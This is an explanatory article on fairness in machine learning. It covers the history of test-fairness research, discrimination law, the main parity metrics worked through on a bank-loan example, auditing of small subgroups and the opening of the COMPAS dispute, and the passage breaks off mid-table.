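# Fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning: parity metrics and contested values

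## How the research field arose and the ideas it works with

Fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning is a research field, centred on computer science, that studies automated decisions about people. Researchers ask whether these decisions treat social groups fairly, who is responsible for them, and whether outsiders can understand them. The field took its present form with a workshop in 2014. Its annual conference, held since 2018, also draws lawyers, statisticians and social scientists. The field is best known for parity metrics, which are statistics that must be equal, or nearly equal, across groups for a system to count as fair.

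### A bank and its loan applicants

A bank wants to decide which personal loan applicants to accept. It has records of past borrowers' income, debts and years in a job, and of whether they repaid. A program uses these records to work out a rule, called the model, that takes a new applicant's details and returns a score between 0 and 1. In this example, the score is an estimate of the probability of repayment. The bank accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold, and refuses the rest.

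Before any of this, the bank had to make two choices. It chose a target variable, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict, such as full repayment within three years. It also chose an objective, the quantity that the whole system should maximise or minimise, in this case profit. The objective affects where the bank sets the threshold. If the bank earns 1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on one that goes bad, lending to someone with repayment probability p brings in 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so a profit-seeking bank sets the threshold there. A lender that also wanted to get credit to people who have none would set a lower threshold, even with the same model and scores.

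The applicants fall into two groups, A and B. B is a protected group, meaning that its members share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which discrimination is legally or morally suspect. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome that the model predicts. Here that outcome is repayment, and 80% of A would repay, compared with 60% of B. A "positive" is a prediction that the outcome will occur, so an acceptance is a positive and a refusal is a negative. Either can turn out to be true or false.

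| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| True positives: accepted, repay | 640 | 420 |
| False positives: accepted, default | 60 | 80 |
| False negatives: refused, would have repaid | 160 | 180 |
| True negatives: refused, would have defaulted | 140 | 320 |
| Accepted in all | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) |

The true positive rate is the share of good payers the bank accepts. It is 80% in A (640 of 800) and 70% in B (420 of 600). The false positive rate is the share of bad payers the bank accepts, which is 30% in A and 20% in B. A good payer from B is therefore more likely to be refused than one from A, although the bank applied the same threshold to everyone and did not consider group membership.

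A positive prediction can be bad news for the person concerned. When a model predicts rearrest, for example, a false positive is someone it marks as dangerous who then commits no crime. A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so those numbers must be estimated.

### Words from discrimination law

The field took much of its language from American discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A bank does this if it requires a higher score from women, or if it adds postcodes to its model in order to keep out a racial minority. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one protected group more than another, even if no one intended it to. The US Supreme Court recognised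 disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991.

A gap between groups does not settle a disparate impact case by itself. According to the law firm Ogletree, the plaintiff first has to trace the disparate impact to a specific hiring practice. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and that the business needs it.

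In August 1978, four federal agencies issued a rule of thumb for judging the size of the gap in their *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under this four-fifths rule, which is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a difference as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The bank accepts 50% of B and 70% of A, a ratio of 0.71, so it would fail. To pass, it would have to accept at least 56% of B, or 560 applicants.

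The rule covers employment, and lending has its own statutes, but researchers have applied the ratio to decisions of every kind. The ratio is a crude measure. A procedure that accepts 98% of one group and 92% of another passes easily, at 0.94, even though it rejects people from the less favoured group four times as often. The ratio also does not depend on who would repay, so the bank could pass by approving sixty of B's refused applicants at random. The rule's official standing is uncertain too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) put rescinding the guidelines on its 2026 agenda, although Ogletree notes that the disparate-impact claim rests on the statute and would survive.

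### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

Several of today's parity metrics are some forty years older than the field. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that researchers studying school and job tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had arrived at many of the same formulas. The match is close because a test is a simple model. Its questions correspond to the applicant details that a model takes as input, and later grades or job performance correspond to the target variable.

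In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal measure of test bias. It uses a single line to predict all students' college grades from their test scores. The test is biased for a group if the predictions for its members are consistently too high or too low, though Cleary thought "unfair" fitted best when they were too low. Cleary tried the measure on three state-supported colleges, identifying students' race from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs, and found little evidence that the SAT, the main American admissions test, was biased. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than they went on to earn. By Cleary's measure this would count as bias in their favour, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may be more biased than the test. Cleary's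 measure cannot detect bias in the grades because it assumes they are correct.

In the same year Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of being hired. He recognized that this was difficult to apply, because an employer can observe whether someone succeeds after being hired, but nobody can observe their probability of success.

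In the 1970s researchers shifted from asking whether a test was fair to asking whether colleges and employers used it fairly. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. For the bank, this ratio is 700/800 (0.88) in A and 500/600 (0.83) in B. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, a criterion that machine-learning researchers reinvented in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, what is now called predictive parity, which requires the same share of selected people to succeed in each group. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, now known as equalized odds.

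The choice among these criteria matters because the same facts about the bank can lead to opposite conclusions. By Cole's criterion, the bank is too hard on group B and should lower the bar for that group, because it accepts 70% of good payers from B and 80% from A. By Linn's, the bank is too lenient on B and should raise the bar, because 84% of the borrowers it accepts from B repay, compared with 91% from A.

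Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that such clashes are no accident, by writing the criteria as correlations. Let r(AY) be the correlation between group and real outcome, r(RY) the correlation between test score and outcome, and r(AR) the correlation between group and score. For normally distributed variables, the conditions come out as follows:

- Cleary's criterion requires r(AR) = r(AY) / r(RY).
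- Thorndike's requires r(AR) = r(AY).
- If group membership is to make no difference to the scores of people with the same outcome, then r(AR) = r(AY) × r(RY).
- A fourth condition, close to what is now demographic parity, or equal rates of favourable decisions, is simply r(AR) = 0.

If group membership correlates with outcomes at r(AY) = 0.2, and a moderately predictive test correlates with outcomes at r(RY) = 0.5, a fair test must correlate with group membership at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the criterion. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in outcome. The disagreement grows as the test becomes less predictive, because Cleary's criterion then allows a stronger correlation between scores and group membership.

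The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to test fairness, after which the search for a formula largely stopped. Cole and Michael Zieky wrote in 2001 that about thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair. Several participants had already explained why. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and asked researchers to deal with them explicitly. Darlington had wanted to replace "cultural fairness" with an open choice about how to balance accuracy against admitting members of a disadvantaged group, with a numerical weight for each. Petersen and Novick wanted to treat selection as a problem of social utility.

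Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the early work on test fairness died out as it turned towards identifying fairness unambiguously and lost touch with practical needs in politics and law. Their history also offers a second explanation, that the politics turned hostile. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice that critics called "race-norming". It began without public debate, became fiercely controversial, and ended when Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer who tries to correct a disparate impact by setting different standards for different groups therefore risks committing disparate treatment. Test designers still use one narrower technique, which is to check for individual questions that people of equal ability answer correctly at different rates depending on their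 group.

### From data mining to a conference

Computer scientists took up the subject separately, mostly without knowing this history. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*. They searched databases of past decisions for rules of the form "applicants with these features get refused", and measured how much the refusal rate rose when the rule also named a protected group. They also showed that deleting the protected trait from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a rule about a neighbourhood can pick out largely the same people.

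Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst then connected this technical work to the law. Their article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which circulated as a draft before appearing in the *California Law Review* in 2016, explains how each step in building a model can disadvantage a protected group. The disadvantage can come from the choice of target variable, past decisions that reflect prejudice, records that cover some groups poorly, or seemingly neutral inputs that act as proxies for race or sex. Barocas and Selbst doubted that Title VII would prohibit much of this, because an employer can answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that the model predicts job performance.

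Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised the 2014 workshop that gave the field its name, at NeurIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to a White House review of big data, which had warned of discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent and called for more technical expertise to stop them. The announcement's opening question to researchers was "How can we achieve high classification accuracy while eliminating discriminatory biases?" That wording, which shaped much of the later work, makes fairness a constraint on a prediction task and takes the task itself as settled.

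Public interest grew after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. By February 2018 the workshop had become a conference, and researchers met for two days at New York University's law school. In a press release, the organisers said they expected 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 participants. The two best-paper prizes went to a study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classification and a case study of risk scores for calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Google and Facebook's research arm were among the funders. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and changed its name from FAT* to FAccT right after the 2020 meeting.

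ACM FAccT's stated scope is wider than the workshop's question. Its statement of purpose includes whether people should hand decisions to computing systems at all, as well as economic incentives and the distribution of power.

### What the conference has published

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, checked how far the papers matched that scope. They sorted all 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 meetings by hand, including 38 extended abstracts, and allowed a paper to fall under more than one heading. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with gaps in outcomes between social groups; few looked at whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability consisted largely of auditing tools and industry standards, and very little of it concerned regulation or how to enforce it. However, an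 automated analysis of the papers' vocabulary showed accountability becoming more prominent every year.

The data behind the papers were narrower still. Of 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income (an extract of US census records), 13 used the COMPAS data and 8 used a file of German credit applicants. Only 23 of the 224 papers used data newly collected for the study. Results that look general may therefore partly reflect the peculiarities of a few old datasets.

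Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 (6.5%) replied. Respondents rated the mixing of disciplines at 3.95 out of 5, but its effect on peer review at 3.11. They rated the development of algorithms highly for intellectual merit but clearly lower for its effect on the world. In their free comments, some complained that researchers improve a technology step by step without asking whether anyone should use it, and some feared that companies cite narrow definitions of fairness to excuse what they already do. Others objected to the dominance of American values or to open disdain for engineers.

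These opinions deserve much less weight than the count of papers. The respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% ticked "liberal" and none ticked conservative or libertarian; the rest wrote in an answer, most often "socialist". The five researchers behind the study say they are on the left too. Nobody can tell from 60 replies whether the respondents resemble the wider membership, but if they do, a group with fairly uniform politics has been choosing which disparities to measure and which values to leave out.

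Nobody seems to have repeated the full count since, but reviews from 2025 reach similar conclusions on narrower questions. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the proceedings of FAccT and of AIES, a sister conference on AI and ethics, for papers that mention trustworthiness. They found 241 and kept the 43 that dealt with it substantially. They concluded that the research often pursued technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations, and that those with the power to define trustworthiness shaped what it meant. Their sample is too small and too narrow in topic to show what share of the whole literature still concerns gaps between groups. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a ten-year review of 189 papers from FAccT and other venues, reports that research on bias in AI uses a narrow idea of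 bias, centred on gender.

The field is now too large to measure by counting one conference's papers. The same review found 734 FAccT entries in the ACM's library from 2019 onwards, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) lists three other conferences focused on fairness. FAccT's 2026 meeting, in Montreal, included papers, tutorials, a doctoral colloquium and a separate strand called CRAFT ("Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency"). FAccT has already issued a call for papers for 2027.

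Suppose the bank follows the literature's most popular advice and adjusts its thresholds until one of the ratios above is equal for A and B. It can then say that, by that measure and on those records, the two groups fare alike. A rejected applicant might still ask why the bank chose to predict repayment within three years, or why its profit should determine the threshold. How much does a parity metric settle about such a system?

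## The statistical definitions of fairness between groups

Whether a bank's lending system counts as fair between groups depends first on which metric the bank picks. Researchers have proposed dozens, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) sorts nearly all of them into three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Separation compares how often the system rejects people in each group who would have repaid, and how often it approves people who would not. Sufficiency compares how often people in different groups repay when they received the same score or decision.

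The definitions use four variables. G is the applicant's group, Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), R is the model's score, and D is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). A vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | G = B) is the probability that an applicant from group B gets a loan.

### A loan example

A model can satisfy one family of fairness definitions while violating another. In a smaller example, 60 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay their loans, compared with 30 of the 100 in group B. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group.

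| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, default | 8 | 14 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 32 | 56 |
| Approved in all | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 63% |

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The decision is then statistically independent of the group, so knowing an applicant's group does not help predict whether they got a loan. The model approves 56% of A and 38% of B, so it fails demographic parity. Auditors usually don't require exactly equal rates, and instead set a maximum difference between them or a minimum ratio, as in the four-fifths rule.

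The moral idea is that groups have an equal claim to what an institution distributes. People who hold this view can accept that some applicants are better qualified than others. They can argue that talent and effort vary between individuals but average out across large groups, so a gap between groups suggests unequal chances earlier in life. This is most plausible where past exclusion explains why one group's records look worse, or where the records are a poor guide to merit.

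As with the four-fifths rule, the bank could pass by approving people at random, here 18 of the 62 it refused in B. Only about two of the 18 would repay, and the share of B's approved borrowers who repay would drop from 63% to 46%. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warned of a deliberate version they called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an institution picks unqualified members of a group and later uses their failures to justify rejecting the rest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that this can happen without malice, when a firm selects less skilfully from one group because its long experience is with another.

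A perfect model would also fail, because it would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B. All three families of metrics cover only people who apply, so if the bank scared off half of B's would-be applicants at random, none of the rates would change.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing only people with the same true outcome. Equalized odds requires

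P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. The loan model meets this condition because its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20% in each group. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. People who would repay (y = 1) must have the same chance of approval in each group, but the approval rate for people who would default can differ. It suits cases in which a wrongful refusal does more harm than an undeserved approval.

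This definition rests on the moral idea that everyone who would repay has the same claim to a loan, whichever group they belong to. Approval rates may differ between groups, but only because the groups contain different shares of people who would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly therefore always satisfies the definition.

The two metrics also affect who loses out when a bank has poor information about one group. If the bank understands group B poorly and uses one threshold for everybody, it may turn away many people in B who would have repaid. Under equal opportunity, the bank has to lend to B more freely and absorb the extra defaults until it finds better data. Hardt and colleagues saw this incentive to find better data as a main attraction of their proposal.

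All of this assumes that Y accurately records what people did or deserve. Even if it does, Barocas and colleagues consider equal error rates the hardest of the three conditions to tie to a moral principle. The case for equal error rates is clearest in face recognition, where everyone has an equal claim to be recognized correctly. Loan applicants, by contrast, differ in how likely they are to repay, and when base rates differ between groups, even the most accurate possible model will generally have unequal error rates.

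### Calibration and predictive parity

The third family reverses the comparison. It starts from the score and looks at what happens afterwards:

One statistical definition of fairness requires that people with the same score R have the same probability of the outcome Y = 1, whether they belong to group A or group B:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r.

Calibration within groups adds that both sides must equal r, so 70% of people who score 0.7 must repay in both A and B. Predictive parity applies the same idea to decisions. Auditors often check it only for the favourable decision, which requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1) to be the same in each group. The loan model fails this test because 86% of approved borrowers repay in A and 63% in B. The rates also differ among refused applicants, of whom 27% in A and 10% in B would have repaid.

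These shares follow from the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR:

share of approved who repay = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

For A this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), and for B it is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14). Only p differs between the two, and that difference alone produces a gap of 23 points. When base rates differ, no model can satisfy all three families at once.

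The moral argument is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. A lender who sees 0.7 should not need to know the applicant's race to interpret it, and nobody should get a lower score than the evidence about them supports. This argument is most plausible when someone has to act on the score, as a doctor or an insurer does. A breach can also reveal prejudice, because a loan officer who demands more of applicants from group B than the evidence warrants will give them ratings that understate how often they repay.

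Calibration is a weak safeguard, though, because ordinary training tends to produce it whenever the model can infer people's group from their other details. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, without any fairness constraint, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women.

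A calibrated score can also be useless or harmful. Suppose the bank gives every applicant in A a score of 0.6 and every applicant in B a score of 0.3, and these scores match the groups' actual repayment rates. The model is then calibrated within groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, the bank would lend to everyone in A and no one in B.

A calibrated score also doesn't guarantee predictive parity once the bank applies a threshold. If most of A's approved applicants score 0.9 and most of B's score 0.7, a larger share of A's will repay, even though each score means the same in both groups. The bank can even achieve predictive parity by lending badly. In the loan example, it could lower the repayment rate among A's approved applicants from 86% to B's 63% by approving 35 of the 44 people it refused in A, chosen at random. It would then satisfy predictive parity while lending to 91% of A and 38%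 of B.

### Building a metric into a system

Engineers usually treat a parity metric as a limit on a task that someone else has already defined. The task comes with a loss function, written ℓ(D, Y), which puts a cost on each kind of mistake. For the bank, a default costs 4,000 and a refused good payer costs 1,000 in lost profit. The engineer then solves this problem:

minimise the average of ℓ(D, Y), subject to |P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε.

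Epsilon (ε) is the largest gap allowed. With ε = 0.05, a bank that approves 56% of group A must approve between 51% and 61% of group B. For equal opportunity, ε limits the gap in true positive rates instead of approval rates, and other metrics follow the same pattern.

An engineer can impose the limit before, during or after training. Imposing it during training usually reduces accuracy or profit the least, but it requires access to the raw data and the training program. The engineer can instead change the data before training so that the applicants' details, taken together, no longer reveal their group. If income is the only detail, for example, the engineer could replace each person's income with their rank within their own group. The ranks have the same distribution in groups A and B, so any model trained on them alone will approve both groups at the same rate.

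The remaining option, post-processing, leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions. The method of Hardt, Price and Srebro works as follows:

1. Take the finished score, along with past cases that show each person's score, group and outcome. The engineer does not need the applicants' other details.
2. For each group, try every threshold and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The result is one curve per group, known as an ROC curve.
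3. For equal opportunity, choose a true positive rate and find the threshold that produces it in each group. Calculate the average loss, try other rates, and keep the cheapest. Each group ends up with one fixed threshold.
4. For equalized odds, both rates have to match, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. Look instead at the points that lie on or below every group's curve, and choose the one with the lowest average loss.
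5. If that point lies below a group's curve, use two thresholds for that group. Refuse everyone under the lower one, approve everyone over the upper one, and decide the cases in between with a weighted coin.

Suppose that in group A a strict threshold approves 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, while a lenient one approves 90% and 30%. If the bank flips a fair coin for each applicant who scores between the two thresholds, it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, the rates in the loan example. Two people in the same group with the same score can then get different decisions. A single threshold might have approved 85% of A's repayers and the same 20% of defaulters. By flipping the coin, the bank discards some of its information about A to lower its accuracy there to the level available for B.

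Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouping people as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. They defined a default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender would profit from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared the lender's profit under each rule with what it could make by setting a separate threshold for each group with no fairness constraint.

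| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single threshold. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. The profit figures call for some caution because the researchers could only move the thresholds on a score that another company had built. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan left profits out when they returned to the data, noting that the assumed costs were rather arbitrary and that adjusting thresholds alone may exaggerate the cost of fairness.

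None of these methods changes the loss function ℓ. A bank that trains under a constraint minimises the same loss within a narrower set of options. A bank that changes its data then trains in the usual way, and post-processing picks the thresholds with the lowest cost under the original measure. Even the table above reports fairness as a share of profit. If the loss function omits something that matters to applicants, such as the harm of a debt they cannot repay, closing every gap between groups does not add it.

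Hardt and colleagues warned that passing a parity test does not prove a model is fair, and gave a mathematical example with two hypothetical lenders. In the first case, the lender's score combines financial records with a detail such as the language spoken at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the second, the score is the applicant's income, which differs between groups and directly determines who can repay. Most people would object more to the profiling in the first case than to the use of income in the second. But Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any metric calculated from those three quantities therefore has the same value for both lenders.

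### Fairness between individuals

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed a definition that compares people one pair at a time. Their principle, known as individual fairness, is to treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different applicants x and y are for the purpose of the decision, and let p(x) be the probability that x gets a loan. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

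|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of applicants.

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it approves one applicant and rejects another who is nearly identical, so the system has to make some decisions by lottery. The institution again minimises its own loss, subject to this rule.

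The definition therefore relies on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Where the true similarity can't be known, they would accept the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They admitted that obtaining such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. People may disagree, for instance, about whether an SAT score of 1200 from a poor school is closer to a 1200 or a 1400 from a rich one, and much of the argument about fair admissions is over this kind of question. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the right measure will often not be a simple function of the recorded details, and nobody can guarantee from a sample that the rule holds for every pair of people.

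Individual fairness does not ensure parity between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap it permits depends on the distance between the groups, measured by how much the members of one group would have to change to match the other. In the loan example, suppose everyone agrees that all repayers are alike, all defaulters are alike, and the two types are at distance 1. Making group B match group A would mean changing 30 of B's 100 members from defaulters into repayers, so approval rates may differ by up to 30 percentage points.

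Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compared each person with an imagined version of themselves. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Let X stand for the applicant's other details, and D(G←B) for the decision they would have received had their group been B. For an applicant in group A, the condition is

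P(D(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A).

Working out how a decision would change if a person belonged to a different group requires a causal model, a set of equations describing what affects what, because group membership may also have affected the person's schooling, job and income. Suppose that income in thousands equals a person's own ability, plus 10 for members of group A. Someone in A who earns 50 has an ability of 40, and would earn 40 in group B. A lender who relies on income may treat the two versions of this person differently, while one who relies only on ability cannot.

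Using the protected trait can help a model satisfy counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who charges drivers of red cars more because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer who ignores race overcharges them. Including race in a simple linear model separates the taste for red from aggression, which lets the insurer charge them fairly.

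They also tested the idea on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex had affected the students' test scores and earlier grades, and tried to infer an unobserved "knowledge" that was independent of both traits. Predictions from knowledge alone had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. They still fitted the model to minimise error in predicting the recorded grades, although they believed those grades were biased.

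Accepting that small loss of accuracy achieves counterfactual fairness only if the causal model is right, and data cannot confirm that it is. Kusner and colleagues write that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to the real one. Two analysts who disagree about how race affects income can therefore disagree about whether the same loan decision was fair.

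Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treats the two as nearly equivalent, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The law-school model shows why they look alike. If knowledge is independent of race and sex, predictions made from it alone have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. The individual comparison still requires more than equal totals, since a system can match the totals by favouring half of a group and penalising the other half.

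### Small and intersecting groups

A model can satisfy a parity metric for each group and still fail it badly for subgroups. Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from men in group A, women in A, men in group B and women in B. It approves 70% of A's men and B's women, but only 30% of A's women and B's men. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, as do men and women overall, yet some subgroups are 40 percentage points apart. Dwork and colleagues described how an advertiser could exploit this by showing an offer to members of a protected group who would want it and to an equal number of people outside the group who would not. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a related case in which a model favours a group on one detail and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out in the approval rate.

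The obvious remedy is to check every combination of traits, but the subgroups soon become tiny. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 subgroups. In a small subgroup, a large gap may be due to chance. Even with 100 people in each group, as in the loan example, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap in approval rates runs from about 4 to 32 points, if the applicants are a random sample. With 50 people in each group and the same rates, it runs from about −1 to 37 points, so the true gap could be zero.

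Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so that noisy results from tiny groups count for less, but this also discounts real mistreatment of small groups. A 40-point gap for a group that makes up 2% of applicants scores 0.008, less than the 0.01 for a 2-point gap affecting half of all applicants.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. They assume that a subgroup has the same approval rate as everyone else, and reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. When the subgroup and the rest each contain at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals, they use a Wald test, a standard test for large samples. For smaller numbers, they use a Bayesian method to calculate a range of plausible gaps in approval rate from the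 counts and a neutral starting assumption, and report a violation if the range excludes zero.

An audit that uses these tests can miss a disadvantage in a small group. If the model refuses 30% of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only when the model refuses at least six of them. If the model refuses half of all applicants, the threshold rises to nine. If it refuses 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group smaller than 35, even when the model refuses every member, so a result of "no violation" means only that the group has too few people to tell.

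Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. Even if no real gaps exist, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of flagging at least one. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) credits Cherian and Candès (2023) with a method that gives guarantees for many subgroups at once. The paper also criticizes most such work for stopping at the statistics, without guidance on whether an institution should fix the system, watch it, collect more data or do nothing.

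Large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, although few people would call it an injustice. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. They use one procedure to certify violations, which keeps false accusations rare, and another for screening, which keeps missed violations rare. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) extends tolerance-based testing to auditors who can query a system only a limited number of times and must judge the answers as they arrive. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and Tang and colleagues say that choice depends on the legal and ethical setting.

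A cut-off for unfairness that works in one place may mislead in another. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities in which they knew which decision systems were fair. Their audit compares people of similar merit who live in areas with different shares of a protected group. Even a fair system produces some gaps by chance, and their number depends on the city's geography. With a cut-off borrowed from another population, the audit flagged up to 21.0% of the fair systems, against a target of 5%. With a cut-off set for each city, it flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%. The audit detected few of the unfair systems either way, 27.4% with the borrowed cut-off and 22.4% with the city-specific ones.

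The protocol that Jafta and colleagues recommend begins with deciding which people count as comparable and how much outcomes may vary between districts in a fair city. Neither decision can be made by calculation alone. An insurer has good reason to charge more for flood cover near a river, but a lender who marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood may be penalising them for past exclusion. The two patterns can look identical in the outcome data. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to commit to an answer before anyone examines the outcomes, because otherwise it could choose an answer that produced the verdict it wanted.

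## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that parity metrics conflict

In 2016 a news organisation and a software company disagreed about whether a risk score was fair. They examined the same defendants' scores but used different parity metrics. Within months, researchers proved that no version of the score could satisfy both metrics exactly unless it predicted perfectly or the groups' base rates were equal.

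COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe sells it to courts and prison services. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and does not disclose the calculation. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whether to detain people before trial.

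### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and some minor violations. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

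The table shows the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of records. A false positive here is someone with a higher-risk score who was not arrested again. The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again who had low-risk scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
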